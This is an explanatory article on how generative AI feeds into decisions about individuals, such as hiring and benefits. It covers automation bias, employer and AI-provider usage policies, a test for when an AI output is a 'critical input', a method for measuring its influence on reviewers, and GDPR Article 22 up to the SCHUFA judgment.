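# Generative AI and decisions about individuals: critical inputs and human review

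## What does it mean to delegate a decision about a person to AI?

A decision about an individual is a choice by an organisation that changes a particular person's rights, opportunities or treatment. For example, an employer turns down an applicant, a bank refuses a loan, a benefits office stops a payment, or an immigration authority rejects an asylum claim. Organisations have used software in such decisions for decades, mostly to calculate scores. Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, allows staff to delegate more of the work. It can summarise a file, rate it, suggest an outcome and draft the decision letter.

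An organisation that delegates a decision about a person to AI will usually say that a human still decides, and formally one does. This claim matters because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK version, like many organisations' own rules for staff, treat AI that makes a decision differently from AI that only informs one, and they rely on a human reviewer to separate the two. How far the claim is true in a given case depends on what happened before the reviewer opened the file.

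### The stages of a decision

Deciding a claim for housing benefit involves six steps: gathering the evidence (payslips, a tenancy agreement, old correspondence), summarising it, scoring the claim (perhaps for urgency or risk of fraud), recommending an outcome, making the decision, and giving the claimant written reasons. One experienced official may do all six in half an hour without noticing that they are separate. Software makes the separation visible, because an organisation can automate any one step without changing the others.

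Automation researchers have long divided the work in a similar way. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and argued that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and propose an auditable record from source data to final effect. Casework needs a slightly finer division. Summarising and scoring both count as analysis, but only summarising looks like clerical work. Neither scheme has a separate category for written reasons, which matter a good deal to a person who wants to challenge the result.

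People can use AI at every stage of a decision. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), professionals report using generative AI to gather and organise documents such as legal precedents, condense a patient's history before an appointment, and draft the paperwork for an insurance authorisation. Drafting the insurance paperwork is an example of using AI to give reasons. It also connects two decisions, because text that a model drafts in the clinic becomes evidence for the insurer's decision.

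Scoring people is an older use of AI. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by urgency from their symptoms, medical history and demographic details. Scoring can be hard to separate from recommending, because a score works as a recommendation when the people who see it tend to follow it. This happened at Durham Constabulary, an English police force, which in 2017 introduced a tool called HART that rated suspects as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still chose between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions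 use personal data.

A machine can also handle the deciding stage alone. The ICO's companion page, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives the example of a retail bank whose system decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit. No employee looks at the case unless the customer objects. An automatic outcome counts as the system's decision only if the system evaluates something about the person. When a payment terminal rejects a type of card that the business does not accept, the ICO regards the business as having made the decision beforehand.

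Omissions carry over from one stage to the next. A reviewer cannot weigh a document that the search missed or a fact that the summary dropped. The EDPS points out that by the time a recommendation appears on the screen, the system has already selected the data it treats as relevant and drawn inferences from them. Office tools do something similar on a smaller scale. Slack AI, for example, condenses long message threads and picks out the open questions. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), a study of how people catch errors in AI answers, notes that such tools often supply the first interpretation of the information people rely on. An organisation can therefore delegate most of the thinking behind a decision to AI while its staff make only the final choice.

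### How generative AI differs from scoring software

Legislators wrote most of the existing rules with scoring software in mind. A credit-scoring model typically takes a fixed set of facts about a person, such as income and past defaults, and returns a number. It returns the same number whenever it is given the same facts. Someone has to buy or build the model, connect it to the customer database and choose the score below which the bank refuses credit, so there is normally a contract, a threshold and a person responsible for both.

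In its revised orientations for EU institutions, the EDPS (2025) describes generative AI as deep-learning models that generate text, images and other content based on their training data. Large language models (LLMs) are the kind that generate text.

A judgement is harder to recognise in text than in a number. A score of 540 is plainly the output of a machine, and a reader knows to ask what it is based on. A line such as "solid experience, some unexplained gaps" reads like a description of the file or a note from a colleague, but it contains a judgement about what counts as solid and which gaps need explaining. A reviewer given a well-written paragraph may see little reason to open the document it summarises.

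The generated paragraph may also be false. The US Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, in force since February 2026, requires staff to review generated text before it goes into official documents, partly because of hallucinations, or fabricated statements that look plausible and confident. An LLM can invent a dismissal or a degree and include it in a summary in the same tone as everything else. Scoring software also makes mistakes, from out-of-date records or a badly fitted model, but it does not invent facts like these.

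The same prompt can produce different answers on different occasions. The Department of the Interior tells its staff that this variation is by design, and that reducing it, which some tools allow, does not necessarily make the output more accurate. Two nearly identical applications can therefore receive different summaries, and an official who reruns a disputed case may not see the output that led to the rejection.

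Staff can delegate a decision to AI without buying anything. A caseworker who pastes a letter into a chatbot and asks for a rating from one to five has built a small scoring system that no procurement officer, lawyer or data protection specialist has seen. The Department of the Interior lets staff use personal accounts with AI providers, including free ones, as long as they enter no sensitive data. Personally identifiable information counts as sensitive, so a job application belongs only in an approved tool. But each employee has to work out which data are sensitive, and if one gets it wrong, there is no purchase order to show that the tool was used.

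Many of these uses are harmless. The ICO considers that summarising a meeting will in most cases have no legal or similarly significant effect on anyone, and so falls outside the rules on automated decisions. That seems right for a weekly team meeting. Summarising an asylum interview is the same task, but an omission there could matter a great deal.

### Five terms

*Profiling* is automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. One of the ICO's examples is an insurer whose system analyses drivers' social media posts, classes each driver as safe or unsafe and sets the premium accordingly. Profiling does not always lead to an automated decision, since a person may weigh the profile along with other factors.

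A *solely automated decision* is one that an organisation takes without meaningful human involvement, even if a person formally approves it. Involvement is meaningful when someone considers the case before the decision takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The ICO wants the involvement to be active and "not just a token gesture".

*Human in the loop* describes an arrangement in which a person must act on each AI output before it takes effect. The term does not specify what the person does at that point. In their introduction to a collection of research on the subject, Wagner and Kuebler (2025) argue that the idea has to move beyond simplistic "human approval" models.

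*Rubber-stamping* is approving an AI output without considering whether it is right. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Experiments have found it even in experienced radiologists. The two often occur together, but someone with 300 files to clear by Friday may rubber-stamp them just to save time, and a reviewer with automation bias may read the whole file and still follow the AI's recommendation. Where operators accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS regards the process as automated in effect. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation".

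### From France in 1978 to the GDPR

Lawmakers worried about automated decisions well before such decisions were common. In the 1970s a news report revealed that the French government planned to link its records on citizens through a single identifier, in a project called SAFARI. The scandal led to France's data protection act of 6 January 1978. According to *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020), early German data protection laws had not addressed automated decisions, and the French legislators were mostly trying to prevent future practices like the "crime coefficients" they had seen in the United States. They feared that decisions would lose their humane character and that officials would use the computer to escape responsibility. They also conceded that human decisions are fallible.

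The government's 1976 draft would have stopped courts and public authorities from using automated processing as the only basis for a decision that appraises someone's conduct. Parliament extended the rule to private bodies and made it stricter for courts. Under the final text, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), a court may not base such a decision on an automated profile at all, and an administrative or private decision may not have one as its only basis. *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978* (1978), the official English translation, also gives people the right to know and dispute the data and logic behind automated results used against them.

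The French act barred courts from using a machine-generated profile even as one input among several, but outside court it prohibited only decisions based on the profile alone. The rest of Europe inherited this weaker rule. In France, the courtroom rule survives as Article 47 of the amended act, which a ministerial reply published by the Assemblée nationale describes as the main guarantee against wholly algorithmic justice.

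In 1990, the European Commission proposed a data protection directive that included a right not to be subject to administrative or private decisions that had automatic profiling as their "sole basis". In its 1992 explanation of an amended draft, which Djeffal quotes, the Commission warned that a machine's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character" and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. This is automation bias, in which a person takes part in the decision but defers to the machine. Yet the rule the Commission was explaining covered only decisions based "solely" on automatic processing.

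The word stayed in Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive of 1995. The article gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that had legal or other significant effects on them and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate such things as their performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. That list fits scoring software closely. The article made exceptions for contracts and for decisions that a law authorised, with conditions such as a chance for people to put their point of view.

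In 2014, while the EU was working to replace the directive, the European Parliament proposed that profiling with significant effects should not be based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. This could have covered many cases where a person approves a machine's recommendation with little scrutiny. "Predominantly" was dropped in negotiations with the Commission and the Council. Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, as the directive did. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) records that the UK replaced its own version of Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026.

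Many automated systems supplement human judgement, and *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) concludes that such systems appear to fall outside Article 22. Generative AI adds more systems of this kind. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) also criticises the article for not addressing cases where a language model's output shapes how people see a matter without any formal decision.

### A recruiter with 200 applications

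In a hypothetical case, a recruiter has 200 applications and 20 interview places. A language model summarises each application and marks it green, amber or red. It marks 40 green. The recruiter reads those 40 closely, glances at the other 160, and chooses whom to interview.

The model has summarised and scored the applicants' files. Because the recruiter reads the green files and skims the rest, the colour also works as a recommendation. The scoring is also profiling, because it predicts how suitable each applicant would be for the job. The recruiter makes the decisions, so formally there is a human in the loop for all 200 people.

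The recruiter's attention is very unevenly spread, though. If all 20 places go to green files, a green applicant has on average an even chance of an interview and everyone else has none. If the model marks a weak application green, the recruiter reads it closely and will probably notice the mistake. But if the model misses a qualification on the third page of a strong application and marks it red, the recruiter sees a red mark and a summary that agrees with it, and glances at the file, perhaps without reaching the third page. Mistakes against applicants are mostly in the other 160 files, where the recruiter is least likely to find them.

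## When is an AI output a critical input?

Whether the recruiter with 200 applications broke a rule depends on how the employer worded it. If AI must not decide who gets an interview, the recruiter complied, because a person chose all 20 interviewees. If AI must not help with hiring decisions, the recruiter broke the rule by using the first summary. If a person must review every AI output, the recruiter complied only if a glance counts as review.

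An employer might want something in between, where AI may help with a decision but not settle it. An AI output is a *critical input* if a different output would probably have changed the decision. None of the policies discussed here uses the phrase, but some use similar ones, such as "significant influence" or "substantially assists". Judges applying the GDPR have asked a similar question, whether a decision "draws strongly" on a score, and US agencies ask whether an output is "a principal basis" for a decision. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* applies the US test to government recruitment.

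### What employers forbid

Some rules restrict only decisions that AI makes alone. The ICO's *Internal AI Use Policy* (2025), which covers the UK regulator's own staff, permits solely automated decisions only where they would have no legal or similarly significant effect on anyone. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania has a looser rule, under which agencies must evaluate "how much decision-making they allow the AI solution to make" and take particular care over decisions with a programmatic or financial outcome.

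Other organisations specify who is responsible for a decision but not what AI may contribute to it. Socitm's *GenAI template background updates and future considerations*, which accompanies a model policy for UK councils, states that responsibility for decisions "always rests with the organisation and its people". The recruiter could accept this responsibility for all 200 outcomes without ever reading a red file.

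Human review is the most common requirement. The *Generative AI Policy Template* (2024) recommends it for generated content or decisions, "especially those impacting individuals' rights or wellbeing", and the University of Michigan's *Guidelines for the Appropriate Use of AI in HR* call for "human confirmation" of outputs. The Department of the Interior requires similar review for official documents and does not forbid staff to use AI in decisions.

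Reviewers often have to check something narrower than the decision itself. Good Food Institute's *Generative AI and automated decision-making tools usage policy* (2024) requires the charity's staff to review all AI content for accuracy. Although its title mentions automated decision-making, the policy contains no rule on decisions about people. An accuracy check would catch an invented degree in a summary of an application, but it could miss the omission of the applicant's best qualification, because every sentence in the summary can still be true.

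The ICO also treats review as a check for accuracy. By default, a person must review every AI output and amend it where necessary. The board that oversees the ICO's AI programme can agree exceptions, taking into account the risks to users, to the people whose data are involved and to the quality of the ICO's work. Under the policy, manual review of every output may be unnecessary where the impact is low, or where the ICO has identified, documented and adopted other safeguards. The second condition, read alone, could cover high-impact work, but the separate limit on solely automated decisions still applies.

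The ICO's policy requires staff to log any AI use with "a significant influence on a decision-making process" in the UK government's standard format for algorithmic transparency records. It also says that wherever AI is involved in decisions, people must be able to contest the result and, if necessary, obtain redress. Both requirements apply even when the AI doesn't decide alone. The policy doesn't define "significant", so staff need some version of the critical-input test to decide which uses to log.

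A few organisations go further and restrict AI assistance. UW–Madison's *Guidance for AI Use in HR-related Work* (2024) discourages staff at the American university from using AI for "anything related to employee performance". One reason it gives is that AI summaries may oversimplify "complex human factors" and lead to unfair decisions. The Council on Criminal Justice (2026) advises US justice agencies to set out permitted and prohibited uses of general-purpose AI. It suggests prohibiting, for example, recommendations about a person's liberty and evidence summaries that staff present as original analysis. In its view, someone who pastes generated text into a court filing without substantive review has delegated a professional judgement to a machine.

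Information and Privacy Commission NSW's *IPC Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) comes closest to banning critical inputs. The commission, an Australian state's privacy and information regulator, forbids its staff to use open-access tools such as ChatGPT to "perform, provide input into performing, or otherwise assist in performing" a statutory decision, such as the outcome of a privacy complaint. The ban covers any input, however small, and extends to recruitment decisions unless the data are de-identified and publicly available, so staff cannot use these tools on job applications.

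The commission's executive can approve an exception to the ban after a written risk assessment, and staff may be able to do the same work with a closed tool that the commission has approved for internal use. Much of the concern is confidentiality, since the commission lists the ban among its safeguards against staff putting personal information into prompts. A closed tool may solve that problem, but its summary of a complaint could influence the outcome just as much.

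### What AI companies forbid

Organisations that buy generative AI also have to follow the supplier's rules. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars automated decisions that materially harm individual rights "without human supervision in high-risk domains", such as employment, finance, housing and social welfare. An earlier version barred automated decisions in such domains and did not mention supervision. In *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google said the rewording introduced no new policies and did not change enforcement. Supervision can mean less than review, since a manager who looks at a system's monthly results supervises it in some sense without examining anyone's case.

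OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The areas include employment, housing, credit, insurance, essential government services and migration. An earlier version covered only "high-stakes decisions". The new wording covers transactions, submissions and "other steps" that materially affect a person's rights or access to services. Moving an application to a pile that nobody will read is arguably such a step, even if the formal rejection comes later. OpenAI does not define review, so the recruiter could argue that a glance is enough.

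That argument would be harder to make under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. The version in force from 12 November 2026 requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation before anyone uses it to implement a decision. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output and the authority to change it. The person affected must also learn that AI was involved. In employment, high-risk recommendations include "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates". The recruiter's colour marks clearly qualify, and it is hard to describe a glance at a red file as meaningful review.

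Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of its changes as clarifications, but one change matters a good deal to employers. Under the previous version, announced in Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, the high-risk requirements applied only when a model's outputs were "consumer-facing", so marks that only a recruiter sees probably fell outside them. The requirements now apply to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation.

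They still exclude internal summarisation and analysis that is not itself the "ultimate" recommendation. If the recruiter's tool produced summaries without colours, Anthropic's review requirement might not apply. Yet a summary that omits a qualification can lead to a rejection just as a red mark can. Anthropic bases its requirement on the task the model performs, which is easier to apply than a test of how much the output influences the decision, but the two don't always give the same answer.

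Anthropic also waives human review for some decisions that wholly favour the person, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. A partial approval doesn't qualify. The waiver doesn't cover hiring, which makes sense when places are limited, because a green mark that helps one applicant get an interview takes the place from someone else. In criminal justice, Anthropic forbids customers to use its models to "make or suggest" decisions to investigate, charge, detain or sentence, even with human review. Courts and police may still use the models for legal research and analysis that does not serve those purposes.

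Suppliers have limited means of enforcing such rules. Anthropic monitors use and can suspend a customer's access. It may be able to see that a customer asked for a ranking of applicants, but it normally can't tell from the prompt whether anyone then read the applications.

### Five ways to apply the test

Suppose that before the employer bought the tool, the recruiter spent a week reading every application in full. Four invented applicants show how much the answer depends on the way someone applies the critical-input test.

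Priya's application is good, but similar to a dozen that the model marked amber. Hers is green, and she gets an interview. Tom's is also green, but the recruiter reads it closely and rejects him. Leila is the strong applicant whose qualification on page three the model missed. Her application is red, and the recruiter rejects her after a glance. Marek's is also red, and he lacks a licence that the job legally requires.

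**Would the outcome change without the output?** This question is the closest to the definition. Without the marks, the recruiter would have read Leila's third page and probably interviewed her. Priya would have competed with the dozen similar applicants and might well have lost. The output was probably critical for both. Tom and Marek would have been unsuccessful anyway. This test is difficult to apply because all four answers depend on what would have happened without the output. If the recruiter used to read the first 60 applications and stop, Leila's chances without AI depend on where she was in the pile.

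**Did the reviewer see the underlying evidence?** The recruiter read Priya's and Tom's applications, so by this test the output was not critical for them. It was critical for Leila and Marek, whose files the recruiter only glanced at. An employer can check this fairly easily, for instance from a record of which documents the recruiter opened and for how long. But a reviewer who sees the evidence may still not judge it independently. The recruiter already knew Priya's file was green when they opened it, and someone who expects a good application may read an ordinary one generously.

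**Did the output determine who received attention?** It did in all four cases. Batvoice's *AI Usage Policy* applies this test and bars staff from filtering applicants with AI because "the AI effectively makes a decision". The test describes what happened to Leila better than a rule about final decisions could. However, it also counts the output as critical for Marek, whom no amount of attention would have helped. Taken literally, it would make almost any AI output used to sort a queue a critical input.

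**Could the organisation justify the decision without the output?** The Government of Canada's *Artificial intelligence in the hiring process* requires hiring managers who use AI to be able to explain their decisions. The recruiter can explain three of the four decisions from the applications alone: Priya has suitable experience, Tom had less than others, and Marek has no licence. Leila's rejection fails the test, but only if somebody reads page three. Reasons are also easy to find afterwards. With 180 unsuccessful applicants, "other candidates had more relevant experience" will fit most of them, and a language model can write that sentence. The test is useful for checking whether a decision is defensible, but a defensible decision may still have depended on the AI.

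**Was the output one source among several?** An output can be critical even if the recruiter had other sources, because the number of sources doesn't show how much weight each one carried. Employers like to describe their tools as one source among several. Pinnacle's *Use of AI in Recruiting* tells applicants that AI-generated information is "one factor considered in our hiring process". If that settled the question, the output would not be critical for any applicant, since the recruiter always had the application as well as the summary and the mark. But Leila's recruiter barely used the application itself, and there was really only one source, since the summary and the mark both came from the same model's reading of the same file.

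| The output was critical if... | Priya: green, interviewed | Tom: green, turned down | Leila: red, qualification missed | Marek: red, no licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the outcome would change without it | Probably | Probably not | Probably | No |
| the reviewer did not see the evidence | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| it decided who received attention | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| the decision has no justification without it | No | No | Yes | No |
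| it was not one source among several | No | No | No | No |

Leila's case most obviously went wrong, and four of the five readings cover it. Employers' notices to applicants tend to rely on the one that doesn't. Priya's case is easier to overlook, because she has no reason to complain and the recruiter has good reasons for choosing her. But the marks may still have decided her selection, at the expense of an applicant marked amber.

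Of the five questions, only the one about the outcome measures dependence directly. The questions about evidence and attention can't replace it, but they give useful warnings, since an output is more likely to be decisive when nobody has checked what it is based on. Nobody can observe what the recruiter would have done with Leila's application without the red mark, but an organisation can find out what happens across many cases.

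### Measuring influence

An organisation can estimate how much an AI output affects decisions by hiding it from reviewers some of the time:

influence = P(reviewer decides as the AI recommends, output shown) − P(same decision, output hidden)

The model produces a recommendation for every case, and the organisation saves it. For a random sample of cases, the reviewer decides from the file without seeing the recommendation. Someone then compares these decisions with the saved recommendations. Because the sample is random, the sampled cases should be like the rest apart from what the reviewer saw.

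Suppose a benefits office handles 400 claims, each with an AI recommendation to grant or refuse. Reviewers see the recommendation in 200 cases but not in the other 200. Their decisions match the recommendation in 190 of the first group (95%) and 140 of the second (70%), so its influence is 25 percentage points.

Showing reviewers the AI's recommendation reduces their disagreement with it from 30 cases in 100 to 5.

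The 95% agreement rate alone would not have shown that the output influenced decisions. Another office might have 95% agreement when reviewers see the output and 94% when they don't, which would mean the output has almost no influence. Perhaps most of that office's claims are so straightforward that any competent person or machine would decide them the same way. Low agreement doesn't prove independence either. If reviewers agree with the AI in 60% of cases when they see its recommendation and 20% when they don't, its influence is 40 percentage points.

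Agreement can also be high simply because one outcome is common. Here, a green mark counts as a recommendation to interview and any other mark as a recommendation to reject. If all 20 interviews go to green applicants, the recruiter agrees with the model about 180 of the 200 people, or 90%. But a recruiter who chose 20 applicants at random would still agree with it about 148 of them on average, or 74%, mainly because most applicants would get neither a green mark nor an interview.

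None of the policies sets a number for how much influence makes an output critical. The definition suggests a chance above one half, since it requires that a different output would *probably* have changed the outcome. In the benefits office, reviewers followed the AI in 95 of every 100 cases where they saw its recommendation. In between 25 and 30 of those 95, a reviewer working alone would have decided differently. So for claimants whose decisions matched the recommendation, the chance that the output changed the result averages between 26% and 32%, which is too low for the output to count as critical.

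An office that reports only the average may miss a more serious problem. Suppose that half the recommendations are to grant and half to refuse. Reviewers agree with recommendations to grant in 97% of cases when they see them and 92% when they don't. For recommendations to refuse, the figures are 93% and 48%. The influence is 5 percentage points on grants and 45 on refusals, which still averages 25. When the office refuses a claim on the AI's recommendation, there is a roughly even chance that a reviewer working alone would have granted it.

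Small samples are also unreliable. With 200 cases in each group, the 25-point estimate has a margin of error of about 7 points. With 20 in each group, the margin is about 22 points, so the true influence could be anywhere from about 3 to 47 points. A small employer that hires a few people a year will never collect enough cases to run this test.

The organisation has to hide everything the model contributed. If the recruiter still sees the summary, or receives the files in the model's order of preference, the comparison measures only the effect of the colour. Reviewers also need enough time to decide the hidden cases properly. In hiring, applicants compete for the same places and the same recruiter's attention. If the recruiter sees colours on 180 files and none on the other 20, those 20 may stand out and get an unusually careful reading. It is better to hide the colours on every file for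 randomly chosen vacancies and compare those vacancies with the rest.

Hiding an output also doesn't show how a different output would have affected the decision. A reviewer who leans slightly towards granting a claim might grant it without a recommendation but refuse it if the AI recommends refusal. Replacing a recommendation with its opposite would test the definition more directly, but an organisation could hardly do that to real claimants and would have to use old or invented files.

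The influence measure shows whether the people who formally decide are still doing much of the deciding. A high score does not mean that the decisions got worse, because a model that is right more often than the reviewers may correct their mistakes. To find out whether the decisions got worse, the organisation needs an independent way of knowing which ones were right, or has to test reviewers in other ways, such as adding known errors to the queue.

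### Should an organisation ban critical inputs?

A strict ban on letting an AI output settle a person's case is easy to state, and it guards against drift. In the first month, the recruiter might read all 200 applications and use the summaries to check for anything missed. By the sixth month, the recruiter reads the summaries first and opens only the applications that look promising. The recruiter never decides to hand the work to AI, and may never obviously break a rule that requires "human review". A ban gives the recruiter or a colleague a reason to ask whether AI now does too much.

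Pressure to save time makes drift more likely. The New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *NYC Use Guidance* warns that checking generated output can be "so onerous that it compromises expected productivity gains". A manager who bought a tool to save hours therefore has little incentive to find out whether staff are checking properly. A rule that requires only review depends entirely on work that the organisation may not want to pay for.

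The main objection to the ban is that it is hard to apply. The five readings give conflicting answers for three of the four applicants in the table, even without the one employers favour. Staff also have to apply the rule before they know how they will use the output. Agencies following New York's guidance consider whether an output will "influence policy, resource allocation, or services" or serve "for reference and ideation only". But a caseworker may open a summary for reference, run out of time and base the decision on it, without anyone having chosen to change how it is used.

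A manager would also struggle to detect a breach. Under the ICO's policy, staff who have thoroughly reviewed or substantially edited an output do not have to state that they used AI to draft or summarise a document. That is reasonable for an email, but a case file may then contain no sign of an AI summary that shaped it. By contrast, the New South Wales commission requires staff to keep screenshots of every prompt and output, and to cite their use of open-access tools in internal documents. Its ban on any input is also easier to enforce than a ban on critical inputs, because an investigator has to establish only that someone used the tool, not how much it affected the decision.

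However, the stricter the rule, the more reason staff have to hide what they do. A caseworker who finds summaries useful can make them on a personal phone, and the organisation then cannot measure their influence. Because this use is hidden, it is hard to know how often it happens. AlgorithmWatch, an NGO that studies automated decisions, deliberately set no "hard rules" for its own staff. It gives them principles and a process for discussing cases and building up precedents, which it considers better suited to such a wide range of uses. It took a similar approach in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* (2026), which offers three principles for checking chatbots' influence on decisions and encourages readers to adapt them. This approach probably works best where staff already worry about the problem.

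A ban can also disadvantage applicants. Future of Privacy Forum's *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies* (2026) notes that AI can widen the range of candidates employers consider and make their criteria more consistent. A tired recruiter reading the 190th application in full may also overlook information on page three.

The case for a ban is strongest where one error can do great harm and the organisation handles few enough cases to read each file, as with a dismissal or an asylum claim. For large volumes of work, a rule about conduct that a manager can observe, such as "Nobody rejects an application without reading it", seems more practical than a rule about influence. It could cover tools that substantially assist or replace discretionary decisions, a criterion from the *Sample AI Policy* (2026) of AAIM, an employers' association. The employer can then hide the AI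 outputs for some vacancies to check whether reading the files affects the result. The rule would have protected Leila, but the recruiter would again have spent a week reading applications, which the employer bought the tool to avoid.

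## When is a decision "solely automated" under the GDPR?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. A regulator can fine an employer that breaks this rule up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Regulators look at what the human reviewer actually does, because a literal reading of "solely" would let any organisation avoid the rule by having someone click "approve". The EU's highest court has also held that the decision can be made when a computer produces a score, before anyone at a bank opens the file.

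### The three conditions

For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 is a prohibition. Tosoni (2021), in *The Right to Object to Automated Individual Decisions*, read it as a right that people have to exercise, like the right to object to direct marketing, so an employer could automate its rejections until somebody complained. But the Court of Justice of the EU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that the article is "a prohibition in principle", which applies even if nobody invokes it. This protects people who don't know that there is anything to object to, such as Leila, the strong applicant whom the recruiter rejected after a glance.

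The prohibition applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision". Recital 71, one of the explanatory notes that precede its articles, says that a decision "may include a measure" and gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. A formal letter is therefore unnecessary, and sorting an application into a pile that nobody reads could count as a decision.

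To assess a decision's effects, most organisations rely on guidelines known as WP251, which the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in February 2018. A decision has legal effects if, for example, it cancels a contract, refuses housing benefit or denies someone entry to a country. Similarly significant effects include losing access to credit, health care, a university place or a job opportunity. Nearly all the decisions discussed so far would meet this condition, including a refusal to interview someone.

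### Token involvement

WP251 states that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies machine-generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If a person weighs the system's recommendation with other factors before deciding, the decision falls outside Article 22.

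WP251 also says organisations should record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, when they assess the risks of a system. An employer that did this honestly for the recruiter's 200 applications would find that the level of involvement varied between applicants. The recruiter read Tom's file closely, so a person was meaningfully involved in his rejection. In Leila's case, the recruiter had the authority and competence to offer an interview but did not consider the relevant data. Arguably, her rejection was solely automated and Tom's was not, although the same recruiter handled both.

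Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, identified this problem as one of five that arise when a decision has several stages. A process can have adequate human input in general and still be fully automated for some of the people in it. They also noted that an early automated step can rule out an outcome before the human stage begins. They doubted that courts and regulators could find an interpretation that was clear, fair and consistent across realistic cases.

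WP251 does not settle how to recognise "actual influence". It sets no minimum reading time or override rate (the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change). A reviewer who agrees with the system 500 times in a row may have read every file carefully or never opened one. To show that the review was careful, the organisation has to produce evidence of what the reviewer did, because the GDPR requires a controller (whoever determines why and how personal data are used) to be able to demonstrate compliance.

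### Exceptions and safeguards

Solely automated decisions are lawful only when they are necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person has given explicit consent.

WP251 interprets "necessary" strictly, so an automated decision does not qualify if a less intrusive method would work. Its example is an employer that receives tens of thousands of job applications and may need software to remove the irrelevant ones and make a shortlist. With 200 applications that argument looks weak, since the recruiter used to read them all in a week. Consent is no easier for an employer to rely on, because it must be freely given and regulators doubt that people who need a job are free to refuse.

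A law that authorises automated decisions, for example to detect tax evasion, must contain suitable safeguards. The Court of Justice of the EU added that such a law cannot exempt an organisation from the GDPR's general principles, such as fairness and accuracy, or from needing a lawful ground for using the data.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. According to the Court, a law that authorises automated decisions must provide the same rights. This human intervention is a remedy for someone who has already been subject to a lawful automated decision, whereas the human involvement that WP251 describes comes before the decision takes effect and takes it outside Article 22. If an applicant is rejected automatically and then offered a call with a manager, the rejection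 is still automated, and it was unlawful if no exception applied.

A stricter rule covers what the GDPR calls special categories of personal data, such as data about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Even where one of the three exceptions applies, an automated decision may be based on these data only if the person has explicitly consented to their use or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards must also be in place.

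With scoring software, an organisation could comply by leaving those fields out of the model, but a language model reads whatever is in the file. If an applicant's cover letter explains an eight-month gap by mentioning chemotherapy, the model has the diagnosis and may list the gap as a concern in its summary. The employer might argue that it based the decision on the gap, not the illness, but it would struggle to prove this because it cannot easily tell which sentence of the letter affected the mark.

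### SCHUFA and the score that decided

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA case, after the private German credit agency at its centre. SCHUFA predicts how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics, and supplies the resulting scores to banks and other businesses.

A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but it treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information to its customers, who made the actual decisions. In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She went to the administrative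 court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether the score was already a decision under Article 22.

SCHUFA's position has some force, because a credit agency does not itself grant or refuse loans. But the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and the Wiesbaden court saw that loan applicants would have no way to get it if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to provide it, because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

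The Court of Justice of the EU agreed that this would leave a gap in protection and a risk that organisations would circumvent the article. In its judgment of 7 December 2023, it found that the score met all three conditions. The concept of a decision is broad enough to include the result of a calculation about someone's creditworthiness. The calculation was profiling, and nobody disputed that it was automated. The effect was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court's findings, an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". An agency that produces such a score therefore itself takes an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person.

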